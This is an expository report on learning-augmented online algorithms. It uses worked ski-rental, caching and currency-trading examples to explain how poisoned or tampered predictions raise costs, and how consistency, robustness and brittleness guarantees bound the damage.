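# When corrupted predictions raise the cost of learning-augmented algorithms

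## What is a learning-augmented algorithm, and how can its predictions be corrupted?

A learning-augmented algorithm uses a machine-learned prediction, along with its ordinary input, to make better or faster decisions. The prediction, also called "advice", might be tomorrow's demand on a server, the position of a record in a table, or the running time of a job. It isn't guaranteed to be right, so researchers study both how much good predictions can improve an algorithm's performance and how much bad ones can worsen it.

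Most of the theory concerns online problems, in which the input arrives piece by piece and the algorithm must act on each piece before it sees the next. The textbook example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them once for a price b, but does not know how many days the skiing will last. The skier will overspend by buying on the first day if the season is short, or by renting every day if it is long. A model built on weather forecasts could predict the number of days. A company choosing between renting cloud servers and buying its own machines faces much the same problem.

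The standard example in computing is a cache, a small, fast memory that holds k items and sits in front of a large, slow one. A request for an item already in the cache (a hit) needs no fetch from the slow memory. A request for any other item (a miss) does, and if the cache is full, it must evict an item to make room. The best choice is to evict the item whose next request is furthest in the future. A real cache doesn't know future requests, but a model trained on past traffic can estimate when each item will be requested next.

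Both cases date from 2018. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, introduced a general framework and applied it to caching. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, the corrected version of a NeurIPS 2018 paper, studied ski rental and the scheduling of jobs of unknown length. Earlier theoretical work had given online algorithms hints from an oracle that never errs, and Medina and Vassilvitskii had used a predictor to set reserve prices in auctions. The field has since expanded, and *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose searches ran to 3 September 2026, covers online optimisation, caching, learned data structures, graph problems and mechanism design (the design of auctions and other rules for self-interested participants).

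### Ratios, error and trust

Cost here means decision-level cost, which is the cost of the algorithm's actions in the units of its task, such as money for the skier or misses for the cache. Theorists compare it with the optimum (OPT), the lowest cost possible for someone who knew the whole instance in advance. For a skier who skis x days, OPT is the smaller of b and x. An algorithm's competitive ratio is the largest value, over all instances, of its cost divided by OPT.

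The advice-free baseline is the best standard algorithm for the same task that uses no prediction. For ski rental, the best deterministic baseline has a ratio of 2. For a cache that holds k pages, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than about k, and the best randomised ratio grows with the logarithm of k. These guarantees cover the worst possible input, and Lykouris and Vassilvitskii observe that achieving them makes algorithms too cautious on ordinary inputs. Predictions are meant to recover some of the performance lost to that caution.

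Once an algorithm takes a prediction, a single ratio no longer describes it. Consistency is the ratio guaranteed when the prediction is exact. Robustness is the ratio guaranteed whatever the prediction says. Smoothness covers the ground between them. It is a guarantee of the form

cost ≤ f(η) · OPT,

where η is the prediction error and f is a function that never falls as η grows. If f grows without limit, the algorithm is smooth and still has no cap on its losses. Robustness has a catch too, which Zhao and colleagues spell out: the robust ratio can be worse than the baseline's, because designers often give up some worst-case protection in return for better consistency. (Readers of the early literature should also know that Lykouris and Vassilvitskii used "robust" for something nearer to smoothness and "competitive" for the worst-case cap.)

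The trust parameter λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how closely the algorithm follows the prediction. Here a smaller λ means more trust, but conventions vary, and *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) uses a parameter that increases with trust. The designer fixes λ in advance because nobody can measure the prediction's error until the full input is known. Partial trust alone does not guarantee protection against bad predictions. Suppose an algorithm decides at random, at the start, to follow the prediction blindly with probability 1 − λ and to run the baseline otherwise. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the cost of blind following is unbounded, the cost of this mixture is also unbounded for any λ below 1.

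Prediction error also depends on how it is measured. For ski rental, the usual measure is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual number of days. For caches, some authors add up the differences between predicted and actual request times, while others count the items by which a predicted cache differs from the optimal one. Dallot and colleagues find no consensus on how to choose a measure, and complain that this lets analysts pick error functions that make their own algorithms look good. The choice matters when studying attacks because the same tampering can produce a tiny error in one measure and an enormous error in another.

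### From altered data to higher cost

To raise the cost, an attacker usually needs several things to happen in sequence. Altered data must change the model, the changed model must give a wrong prediction, the wrong prediction must lead to a different action, and that action must cost more. An attacker who alters a trained model's input skips the first step. The effect can grow or disappear at each step.

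An attacker can corrupt predictions by poisoning the data a model learns from. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), which studies models that update with every new data point, restricts the attacker to a fixed set of admissible points. This reflects practical obstacles, since the learner may normalise its inputs and the attacker may have to avoid an outlier detector. A static attacker corrupts part of the dataset once, before learning starts, whereas a dynamic attacker watches the model as it learns and chooses each poisoned point accordingly. Kumar and colleagues count frequent retraining among the advantages of learned predictions because it lets the algorithm adapt to changing data, but it also gives a dynamic attacker more chances to poison the model.

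A model changed by poisoning may still return the same answer on the case that matters. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) defines prediction stability as the probability that the worst poisoning within the attacker's budget, chosen for a given training set and test point, changes the learner's answer at that point, averaged over random training sets and test points. The error rate under poisoning is at most the clean error rate plus this average. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) attaches a guarantee to individual predictions. A label with this guarantee is correct as long as the corruption stays within a given budget, even if the attacker knew the test example beforehand. Both results are about labels that are either right or wrong, whereas a numerical prediction, such as a forecast of skiing days, can be off by a little.

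The algorithm then acts on the prediction, and even a large error may not change what it does. The simplest way to use a ski forecast is to buy on the first day if the predicted number of days is at least b and otherwise to rent throughout. With b = 10, an attacker who moves the forecast from 40 to 12 creates an error of 28 days, but the algorithm still buys. Moving the forecast from 10 to 9 makes it rent instead. Similarly, if an eviction rule throws out the item with the latest predicted return, an attacker can shift most of the predicted times without any effect so long as the same item stays last.

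The final step, from action to cost, varies most from task to task. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii give an example of a task that limits the effect of the error. To find a record in a sorted table, the algorithm first looks at the predicted position and then searches outward in steps that double in size. The number of look-ups grows with about twice the logarithm of the error, so a prediction that is off by a thousand places takes around 20 look-ups and one that is off by a million takes around 40. Errors do more harm in caching, because each eviction changes what the cache holds afterwards, and a single misprediction can have effects long after the request that caused it. *Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions* (2026) describes an online problem in which one incorrect prediction is enough to make the leading learning-augmented algorithm perform only as well as algorithms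 without predictions.

Zhao and colleagues note that a safety mechanism helps only while the signal it needs is available and the action is reversible. A skier who has been renting because of a bad prediction can still buy skis the next day, but in this model a skier who has already bought them cannot undo the purchase.

### Poisoning, tampering and arbitrary advice

Poisoning corrupts a predictor by adding to or altering the data it learns from. Test-time tampering happens after training and changes either the model's input or its output before that output reaches the algorithm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage of the life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It adds that an attack's impact may depend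 on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model.

A poisoned model can keep giving bad predictions until someone retrains it on clean data, while someone who tampers with the predictions themselves generally has to interfere each time. But anyone who controls the channel between model and algorithm can alter predictions without corrupting the model, so a certificate against poisoned training data doesn't help. Legitimate participants can also corrupt predictions. Zhao and colleagues mention participants in auctions and similar mechanisms who understand the predictor and shape its inputs to their own advantage.

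Theorems about robustness ignore all of this and simply assume the worst advice. Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, give the cleanest statement. Write A(σ, φ) for the cost of algorithm A on the request sequence σ when it receives the advice φ. They describe A by two ratios:

r = sup_σ inf_φ A(σ, φ) / OPT(σ)

w = sup_σ sup_φ A(σ, φ) / OPT(σ)

Both r and w are measured on the worst possible input σ, with the most helpful advice for that input in r and the most harmful in w. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a skier who obeys a single bit of advice, "buy now" or "always rent". Correct advice makes this skier optimal, so r = 1, but w is infinite because the advice could be "always rent" in a season that never ends. For the deterministic baseline, which takes no advice, r and w are both 2. Angelopoulos and colleagues had real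 failures in mind, including transmission errors and a malicious party taking over the source of the advice. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) likewise defines robustness as performance when a malicious adversary chooses the most harmful advice.

The adversary in such a theorem is at least as strong as any attacker on the prediction, because w takes the maximum over strings φ that include every false forecast a poisoner or tamperer can produce. The upper bound therefore holds for any attack budget and method.

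There are two limits to this. First, bounds for randomised algorithms often assume an oblivious adversary, who chooses without seeing the algorithm's coin tosses. Kumar and colleagues make this assumption for their randomised ski-rental rule, so their bound doesn't cover an attacker who can watch the tosses. Second, the usual competitive ratio doesn't count the resources used to compute the prediction. It therefore misses the effect of energy-latency attacks, listed by Vassilev and colleagues, which make a model slow or expensive to run.

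A robustness theorem also doesn't show how easily a real attacker could reach the worst case. The most harmful φ may be a forecast that no admissible set of poisoned points can produce, or it may cause harm only in a season that never occurs. For example, an infinite w for the obedient skier doesn't show that anyone can flip the bit. Studies of poisoning typically count the wrong predictions an attacker can cause, but don't measure the resulting actions or their cost.

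### Damage and net harm

In this report, damage is the algorithm's cost with the corrupted prediction minus its cost with the uncorrupted prediction on the same instance. Net harm is the algorithm's cost with the corrupted prediction minus the cost of the advice-free baseline on the same instance.

Suppose again that b = 10, and that the skier follows the forecast blindly. The uncorrupted forecast is exact, but the attacker replaces it with "5 days", so the skier rents throughout. The baseline rents for nine days and buys on the tenth, which costs 19 in any season of ten days or more.

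| Days of skiing | Cost, honest forecast | Cost, corrupted forecast | Cost, baseline | Damage | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 2 | −7 |
| 19 | 10 | 19 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 20 | 11 |

In the 12-day season, the attack succeeds in making the skier pay more than with the honest forecast, but the skier still pays less than someone without a forecast. In general, net harm equals the damage from the attack minus what the honest prediction had saved relative to the baseline. That saving is always 9 in the table, so the damage must exceed 9 before the skier would have been better off with no predictor.

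If the original forecast was already poor, the algorithm may do worse than the baseline even without an attacker. Corrupting the forecast may then do no further harm, or even lower the algorithm's cost by accident.

A robustness guarantee limits both damage and net harm. If the robust ratio is R, the cost under corruption is at most R · OPT. The baseline and the algorithm with its uncorrupted prediction each have a cost of at least OPT, so both quantities are at most (R − 1) · OPT.

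## When does a wrong prediction raise the cost, and how high can the cost go?

Capping the damage takes an algorithm with a finite robust ratio R. Kumar and colleagues obtain one for ski rental by letting the forecast move the purchase day, but only within limits. Let b again be the price of the skis, T the actual number of skiing days and y the predicted number. Under their rule, the skier

- buys at the start of day λb if y ≥ b, and
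- buys at the start of day b/λ if y < b,

rounding both days up to whole numbers. With b = 100 and λ = 1/2, a long forecast (100 days or more) means buying on day 50. A short forecast means buying on day 200, if the skiing lasts that long. The advice-free baseline buys on day 100, so the forecast brings the purchase forward or puts it off, but never to the first day and never forever.

### Deriving the guarantees

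A skier who plans to buy on day m pays T if the season ends before day m, and m − 1 + b otherwise. The worst case for this plan is a season that ends on day m itself, when the skier has just bought the skis and uses them once. The optimum is then the smaller of m and b, so the worst ratio is

1 + (b − 1)/m if m ≤ b,

1 + (m − 1)/b if m ≥ b.

Substituting m = λb into the first line and m = b/λ into the second gives two values just under 1 + 1/λ. The skier buys only on one of these two days, so the rule has a robustness of 1 + 1/λ whatever the forecast. In the example, the worst ratios are 149/50 = 2.98 and 299/100 = 2.99, both within the guarantee of 3.

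To check consistency, suppose the forecast is exact. If the season is shorter than b, the skier rents to the end, which is optimal. If it is longer, the skier pays λb − 1 + b and the optimum is b, so the ratio is just under 1 + λ. In the example, the skier pays 149 and the optimum is 100, which is within the guarantee of 1.5.

Between these two cases, the guarantee depends on the error η = |y − T|. If the forecast y is at least b but the season T is shorter than b, a skier who buys pays at most (1 + λ)b. Since b ≤ y = T + η and OPT = T, the cost is at most (1 + λ)(OPT + η).

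Now suppose that the forecast is short and the season long. If the season ends before day b/λ, the skier rents throughout and pays T = y + η, which is less than b + η = OPT + η. If the season reaches day b/λ, the forecast must have been wrong by more than b/λ − b days, which rearranges to b/λ < η/(1 − λ). The skier pays at most b + b/λ, and therefore less than OPT + η/(1 − λ). Because 1 + λ is never larger than 1/(1 − λ), a single formula covers every case:

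cost/OPT ≤ min{ 1 + 1/λ, 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) · OPT) }.

With λ = 1/2, the guarantee is the smaller of 3 and 1.5 + 2η/OPT. It worsens steadily until the error reaches three quarters of the optimum (75 days in a long season), and stays at 3 for any larger error.

### Four seasons

The formula gives only an upper limit, and many errors add no cost. In a 150-day season, for example, an attacker might lower the forecast from 150 to 101. The formula allows a cost of up to 248 for this 49-day error, but the skier pays 149 with either forecast, because both exceed b = 100 and lead to a purchase on day 50. The rule uses only whether the forecast reaches b, so an attacker gains nothing unless the forecast moves across that threshold.

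In the next table the honest forecast is exact, and the attacker moves it to the other side of 100.

| Season (days) | Corrupted forecast | OPT | Cost, honest forecast | Cost, corrupted forecast | Cost, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | below 100 | 100 | 149 | 299 | 199 |
| 150 | below 100 | 100 | 149 | 150 | 199 |
| 50 | 100 or more | 50 | 50 | 149 | 50 |
| 49 | 100 or more | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

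In the 250-day season, a skier who follows the honest forecast rents for 49 days and then buys. With the corrupted forecast, the skier rents for 199 days and buys on day 200, for a total cost of 299. Any season of 200 days or more gives the same three costs. A false short forecast leaves the skier worse off than the baseline only in these seasons.

In the 150-day season, the same corruption adds only one unit to the cost. The season ends before day 200, when the skier would buy, so the skier rents for all 150 days and still pays 49 less than the baseline skier, who bought on day 100. In a slightly shorter season, the corruption lowers the cost. At 120 days, the skier pays 120 with the corrupted forecast and 149 with the uncorrupted one, because renting throughout is cheaper than renting for 49 days and then buying.

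In the other two rows, the attack raises the forecast. With the uncorrupted forecast, the skier rents for all 50 days. With the corrupted one, the skier buys skis on the last morning, uses them for one day and pays 149 in total, 99 more than by renting throughout. If the season is a day shorter, it ends before the planned purchase on day 50, so the same false forecast adds nothing to the cost.

The corrupted costs in the 250-day and 50-day rows are 2.99 and 2.98 times the optimum, so an attack can come close to the cap of 3. A false short forecast is the easier attack, because someone who tampers with a forecast usually can't choose how long the season lasts. It adds its maximum of 150 to the cost in every season of at least 200 days. A false long forecast adds its maximum of 99 only when the season ends exactly on day 50, and the added cost falls by one for each extra day, to 50 in a 99-day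 season.

### What the cap costs

Kumar and colleagues prove that a skier who follows the forecast blindly, either buying on the first day or never buying, pays at most OPT + η. For small errors, this guarantee is better than the capped rule's. But if the forecast wrongly predicts a short season, this skier pays 1,000 in a 1,000-day season and 10,000 in a 10,000-day season, while a skier using the capped rule pays 299 in both.

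A skier who follows the forecast blindly can lose an unlimited amount only when the forecast is falsely short. When it is falsely long, the skier buys on the first day and wastes at most 99. This maximum occurs when the season lasts a single day, and the skier then pays 100 times the optimal cost.

When the forecast is right, the cap adds 49 to the cost of every season of 100 days or more. The capped skier pays 149 and the blind skier pays 100, because the capped skier rents for 49 days in case the forecast is wrong. With the corrupted forecast, the cap saves money only in seasons of 300 days or more. In the 250-day season, for example, the capped skier pays 299 and the blind skier pays 250.

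The guarantee of 3 is worse than the baseline's 2 because buying on any day other than b raises the worst-case ratio. In the two formulas for that ratio, buying earlier makes (b − 1)/m larger, and buying later makes (m − 1)/b larger. The ratio is lowest at m = b, where it is 2 − 1/b, or 1.99 here. A skier who acts on a forecast moves the purchase day away from b, and moves it further the more they trust the forecast.

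| λ | Purchase day, long forecast | Purchase day, short forecast | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

The two guarantees satisfy (consistency − 1) × (robustness − 1) = 1, so halving the guaranteed excess over the optimal cost under exact forecasts doubles it under the worst ones. Lowering λ lets an attacker add more to the bill by making long seasons look short, but not by making short seasons look long. A false short forecast can add at most about b(1/λ − λ), which is 150 at λ = 1/2 and 990 at λ = 1/10. A false long forecast can add at most b − 1, or 99, for every λ below 1 in the table.

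### Why no deterministic rule does much better

This trade-off is close to the best possible. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a short proof of a result that two earlier papers had reached. The proof starts with any deterministic rule that has a consistency of 1 + λ, where λ is below 1, and a forecast y greater than (1 + λ)b. Given this forecast, the skier plans to buy on day t.

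The forecast might be exact, so the rule must meet its consistency bound of (1 + λ)b in a season of y days. Renting to the end would cost y, and buying after day b would cost at least 2b, both of which exceed the bound. The rule must therefore buy on some day t ≤ b, for a total cost of t − 1 + b. This is within the bound only if t ≤ λb + 1.

Now let the season end on day t instead. The skier has seen exactly the same things up to that morning and therefore buys, paying t − 1 + b when the optimum is t. The ratio is 1 + (b − 1)/t, which is at least

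1 + (b − 1)/(λb + 1).

As b grows, this lower bound approaches 1 + 1/λ, but it is smaller when b is small. With λ = 1/2, it is 2.5 at b = 10, about 2.94 at b = 100 and about 2.99 at b = 1,000. The claim that a 1.5-consistent rule must have a robustness of 3 is therefore exact only in the limit of large b.

Angelopoulos and colleagues remove the gap with a slightly different rule. The skier buys on a chosen day k, no later than b, after a long forecast and on day b after a short one. The consistency is 1 + (k − 1)/b and the robustness is 1 + (b − 1)/k. With b = 100 and k = 50, these are 1.49 and 2.98. They prove that no deterministic rule with that consistency has a lower robustness, even if its advice is arbitrarily long and detailed, because all of that advice may be false.

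The proof shows which losses in the four-season table a designer could avoid and which come with the consistency guarantee. The 50-day season is the one constructed in the proof, and any deterministic rule that does as well on long forecasts must lose about as much in some short season. The cost of 299 in the 250-day season is avoidable. A skier who responds to a short forecast by buying on day 100 pays 199 in that season, and loses nothing when the forecast is exact because the season then ends before day 100.

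But the delay to day 200 helps when the forecast slightly underestimates a long season. Suppose the season lasts 100 days and the forecast is 99. The skier who waits until day 200 rents for 100 days and pays the optimum. The skier who buys on day 100 pays 199 because of an error of one day, whereas the error-dependent bound of Kumar and colleagues is only 152. Their rule has a higher cap when the forecast is too low, but in return its cost rises gradually with the error.

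### Forecasts that give probabilities

The limits on the purchase day still work when a predictor gives a probability for each possible season length instead of a single number. In *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026), the skier finds the purchase day with the lowest expected cost under the predicted distribution. If that day falls before λb, the skier waits until λb, and if it falls after b/λ, the skier moves it up to b/λ. The formula for the worst ratio is highest at the ends of this range, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/λ − 1/b, even if the distribution comes from a malicious source.

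Within that range, the richer forecast can save money. Kim and Fan take λ = 1/3 and a season that lasts either 2b/3 or 2b days, with equal probability. Buying just after day 2b/3 has an expected cost of 7b/6. The rule of Kumar and colleagues can buy only on day b/3 or day 3b, and either choice has an expected cost of 4b/3. The saving is an average over a correct distribution, so it doesn't contradict the worst-case impossibility result.

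*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) uses a different benchmark, the expected cost of the best purchase plan for the true distribution. This benchmark is less demanding than the optimum in hindsight, because even a skier who knows the probabilities doesn't know how long this particular season will be. The paper measures error by the earth mover's distance, the amount of probability that must move multiplied by the number of days it moves. Its basic method computes the best plan for the predicted distribution and then delays the purchase by √b days.

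With a safeguard against very late purchases, the algorithm's cost exceeds the benchmark by order √b when the predicted distribution is exact, and never by more than order b log b. Cui and Dinitz also prove that any algorithm that stays within order √b of the benchmark under exact predictions can exceed it by order b log b under bad ones. A trust parameter λ lowers the cap on the cost to 1 + 1/λ times the benchmark but multiplies the guarantee for good predictions by 1 + λ, much as for a single-number forecast.

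When the prediction is a single number, the blind skier's excess cost is at most η. This guarantee doesn't extend to predicted distributions, where Cui and Dinitz show that no algorithm can keep the excess within a constant multiple of the error plus a term that grows more slowly than b by a fixed power. A very small shift in probability can matter if it falls close to the planned purchase day.

### Random purchase days and random mixtures

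A skier can do better on average by drawing the purchase day at random. Kumar and colleagues draw it from days 1 to λb after a long forecast and from days 1 to b/λ after a short one, with later days more likely. For large b, the consistency is λ/(1 − e^−λ) and the robustness is 1/(1 − e^−λ). At a robustness of 3, the consistency is about 1.22, compared with 1.5 for the deterministic rule. Wei and Zhang prove that no randomised rule can beat this trade-off when b is large. The robustness bound in the 2018 conference version was too small by a factor of 1 + 1/b and has since been corrected.

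These bounds fail against an adversary who sees the draw. If the skier draws day 1, the adversary can end the season that day, and the skier pays 100 when renting would have cost 1.

A cruder way to use chance is the mixture mentioned earlier, a single coin toss between the blind rule and the baseline. Zhao and colleagues separate it from a single rule with a parameter, such as the one that buys on day λb or b/λ. The expected cost of the mixture is

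(1 − λ) × cost of the blind rule + λ × cost of the baseline.

When the forecast is exact, the mixture's consistency is at most (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × 2 = 1 + λ, the same as the deterministic rule's. With λ = 1/2, a skier with an exact long forecast pays 149.5 on average under the mixture, compared with 149 under the deterministic rule. When the forecast is falsely short, the deterministic rule costs 299 whether the season lasts 250, 1,000 or 10,000 days, but the mixture's expected cost rises from 224.5 to 599.5 to about 5,100.

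A mixture that follows the forecast with even 1% probability has no cap on its expected cost, because each extra day of skiing adds 0.01 to it. Drawing the purchase day at random keeps the cost bounded, because every day the skier can draw is at or before day b/λ and renting forever is impossible.

### A bound with two terms

The primal-dual method gives a more general way to combine advice with a cap. In *The Primal-Dual method for Learning Augmented Algorithms* (Bamas, Maggiori and Svensson, 2020), the algorithm's cost satisfies

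cost ≤ min{ C(λ) · S, R(λ) · OPT },

where S is the cost of following the advice blindly on the actual instance. The first term is small when the advice is good. The second doesn't depend on the advice at all.

For ski rental, the method starts by letting the skier buy a fraction of a pair of skis. Let x be the fraction owned so far. Each day the skier rents the missing fraction, 1 − x, and then increases x by

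x/b + 1/((c − 1)b).

The constant c determines how fast the skier buys. Without advice it is about e. Bamas and colleagues lower it to about e^λ when the forecast is for a long season, so that the skier buys faster, and raise it to about e^(1/λ) when the forecast is for a short one. If the skier already owns a fraction x of the skis, the day's purchase costs x + 1/(c − 1) and the rent costs 1 − x, so the day's total is 1 + 1/(c − 1) for any x.

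After a long forecast, this daily cost is about 1/(1 − e^−λ), and the skier owns the whole pair after about λb days. The total is therefore about λ/(1 − e^−λ) · b, which equals C(λ) · S because blindly following a long forecast costs b. The second term comes from a companion problem, the dual, whose value never exceeds the optimum, OPT. Each day the algorithm adds 1 to the dual value after a long forecast, or λ after a short one. The skier's daily cost is at most 1/(1 − e^−λ) times that addition, so the total cost is at most 1/(1 − e^−λ) · OPT.

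A skier can't buy a fraction of a pair of skis, but can treat x as the probability of having bought the pair by that day. The expected cost then equals the fractional cost. This gives the same trade-off as the random purchase day, and Bamas and colleagues independently prove that this trade-off is optimal.

With b = 100 and λ = 1/2, the expected cost is at most the smaller of 1.28 · S and 2.55 · OPT. In the 250-day season with a false short forecast, S is 250 and the second term is smaller, so the limit is about 255. In the 150-day season, S is 150 and the first term is smaller, so the limit is about 191. Randomising lowers the worst losses but causes losses in more seasons. Under a false long forecast, the 49-day season cost the deterministic skier nothing extra, but the randomised skier's expected cost is about 125.

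Measuring the advice by S helps in studying attacks because S is a decision-level cost. When the attacker moves the forecast from 150 to 101, η rises from 0 to 49 but S stays at 100, so this bound doesn't change. This measure also works when the advice is a set of actions with no natural distance from the truth.

Trusting the prediction more raises the cap on cost by different amounts in different tasks. In online set cover, elements arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must choose sets, each with a cost, so that every element belongs to at least one chosen set. For the fractional version, Bamas and colleagues prove a cap of order log(d/λ), where d is the largest number of sets that contain any one element. Lowering λ from 1/10 to 1/100 adds a constant to this cap, whereas in ski rental it makes the cap about ten times as high.

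The method was tested on a networking problem in which a server can acknowledge several data packets at once, but doing so delays some of the acknowledgements. The guarantees have the same form as for ski rental. The bad advice was the best plan for traffic in which packets had been deleted and added at random. Even when the altered traffic was unrelated to the real traffic, the ratios, averaged over ten runs, stayed below the proven caps. The noise was random, and an attacker who chooses which packets to alter could do more harm.

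### Guarantees for each forecast

A single pair of consistency and robustness ratios describes the worst forecast the predictor could produce, but many forecasts allow better ratios. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) defines consistency and robustness separately for each forecast y. It calls a rule strongly optimal if its overall trade-off is the best possible and, for every forecast, no other rule improves one ratio without worsening the other. Its general method fixes an overall cap, finds the best consistency possible for the given forecast, and then chooses the most robust decision with that consistency.

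The rule of Kumar and colleagues fails this test, even for large b. After a short forecast, its consistency is 1 and its robustness is 1 + 1/λ, but buying on day b gives the same consistency and a robustness of just under 2. The rule can also be improved for forecasts slightly above b. If the forecast is 120 days, the skier can plan to buy on day 121. If the forecast is exact, the skier then rents for all 120 days and pays 120 instead of 149. The worst possible ratio under this plan is 2.2 instead of 2.98.

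With b = 100 and λ = 1/2, Li and colleagues choose the purchase day as follows.

| Forecast y (days) | Purchase day | Consistency for this forecast | Robustness for this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 100 to 149 | y + 1 | y/100 | 1 + y/100 |
| 150 or more | 50 | 1.5 | 3 |

The rule is provably strongly optimal as b grows. The overall guarantees are still 1.5 and 3, as the lower bound requires, but only forecasts of 150 days or more now expose the skier to the full risk. An attacker must push the forecast to at least 150, instead of 100, to make the skier waste 99 in a 50-day season. In the 250-day season, a forecast below 100 now leads to a cost of 199. The attacker's best choice there is a forecast of 149, which leads to a cost of 249, compared with 299 under the old rule.

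Li and colleagues compared the rules in 10,000 simulated seasons, each between 1 and 1,000 days long. The forecast was exact with probability p and otherwise had a random error with a standard deviation of 500 days. Their new rule had a lower average ratio than both the older rule and the baseline. When every forecast is exact, the new rule can beat the older one only in seasons of 100 to 149 days, about 5% of the total. Most of its advantage in this test must therefore come from handling wrong forecasts better.

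They also tested a randomised version on records of a smartphone's idle periods, where the choice is between keeping the device running and putting it into one of several sleep states. It had the lowest ratios except when the predictions were very accurate. Blind trust did better then, because the cap again raised the randomised version's ratio.

Even with better guarantees for each forecast, nearby forecasts can lead to very different costs. In a 150-day season, the skier with an exact forecast buys on day 50 and pays 149. With a forecast of 149 days, the skier buys on day 150, the last day, and pays 249.

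## Can a small corruption cause a large loss?

A small corruption can cause a large loss. In the last ski season above, a forecast error of one day raised the bill from 149 to 249. Neither of the two standard guarantees, consistency and robustness, provides a bound specific to small errors, such as a forecast that is 1% off.

Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define the extreme case. Let x be the true value, y the predicted value and r the algorithm's robustness. The algorithm is brittle if, for every ε > 0,

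sup { ALG(x, y) / OPT(x) : |x − y| ≤ εx } = r.

However small the permitted error, there is some instance on which a brittle algorithm's ratio reaches its worst value or comes arbitrarily close to it. Real predictions are almost never exact, so the user of such an algorithm can rely only on its robustness.

Much of the theory is about finding Pareto-optimal algorithms, whose consistency can't be improved without worsening their robustness. For some tasks, every such algorithm is brittle, meaning that a small prediction error can make it perform much worse.

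### Waiting for a peak that never comes

In one-way trading, a trader converts one unit of money into another currency as exchange rates arrive. Each rate lies between 1 and a known maximum M. The trader can sell any fraction at each rate, can't buy it back, and must sell whatever is left at the last rate. With hindsight the trader would sell everything at the highest rate, so the ratio here is the highest rate divided by the trader's proceeds. Without predictions, the best ratio r* solves r* = ln((M − 1)/(r* − 1)) and is about 3.63 for M = 100.

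*Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021) adds a prediction of the highest rate and proves the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness. With M = 100 and a robustness of 4, its formula gives a consistency of 2.67. In *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2024), Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every algorithm with the best trade-off for this task is brittle.

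To keep a robustness of 4, the trader must always have sold enough to end up with a quarter of the highest rate so far, even if the rate collapses to 1. Selling more than this minimum leaves less to sell at the predicted peak, so an algorithm that does so earns less when the forecast is exact and can't have the best consistency. The optimal trader therefore sells only the minimum until the predicted rate appears. If the rates stop just short of it, the trader ends up with only a quarter of the highest rate, and the ratio is 4.

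Suppose the rate climbs in tiny steps to 60 and then falls to its last value. The next table shows the results of the adaptive Pareto-optimal algorithm of Elenter and colleagues, with M = 100 and a robustness of 4.

| Last rate | Proceeds, forecast 60 (exact) | Proceeds, forecast 60.01 | Proceeds, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 30.1 | 27.5 | 23.5 |

By the time the rate nears 60, the trader has sold about 74% of the money. The trader sells the other 26% at 60 if the forecast is exact, but keeps it and has to accept the last rate if the forecast is corrupted. In the first row, an error of less than 0.02% halves the proceeds and leaves the trader worse off than the baseline.

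In the second row, the same error costs only 2.6, and the trader still does better than the baseline. The large loss occurs only if the rate crashes straight after the peak, which someone who tampers with a forecast can't normally arrange. Elenter and colleagues themselves say that a steady climb followed by a fall to the lowest possible rate never happens in real markets.

The direction of the error matters too. If the attacker lowers the forecast to 55, the trader sells everything at 55 and still earns about 28.7.

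### Choosing the shape of the loss

Elenter and colleagues propose that the user decide in advance how the ratio may grow with the error. The user divides the possible peak rates into intervals and sets a limit on the ratio for each, with the lowest limit around the prediction. These limits form a performance profile. The algorithm works upwards through the intervals and sells as little as it can while meeting each limit. If the money runs out before the rates reach M, no algorithm can meet the profile. Otherwise, the amounts it calculated become the trading rule. The user can scale all the limits up or down to find the tightest feasible profile.

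In their tests, the profile allows a ratio of 4 in general and sets the lowest feasible ratio for peaks within 10% of the forecast. For a forecast of 60, that ratio is about 2.28 for any peak from 54 to 66. In the crash to 1, the trader then earns 26.3 whether the forecast is 60 or 60.01, which is 3.7 less than the Pareto-optimal trader earns with an exact forecast. An attacker must now raise the forecast above 66.7 to reduce the proceeds to 15.

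The sharp drop is therefore still there, 10% further away. A profile with more intervals can split it into several smaller drops, and the limits can differ between the two sides of the prediction.

Elenter and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 simulated worst-case sequences in which the true peak was within 10% of the prediction. The profile improved the ratio by 20% to 50% when the prediction was too high and worsened it by 10% to 20% when the prediction was too low. On 20 sequences of minute-by-minute Bitcoin rates, it did better on 12, by roughly 15% to 30%, and worse on 8, by at most about 10%. Neither test used errors chosen to do harm, but an attacker would choose overestimates, where the profile helps most.

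### The same cliff in other tasks

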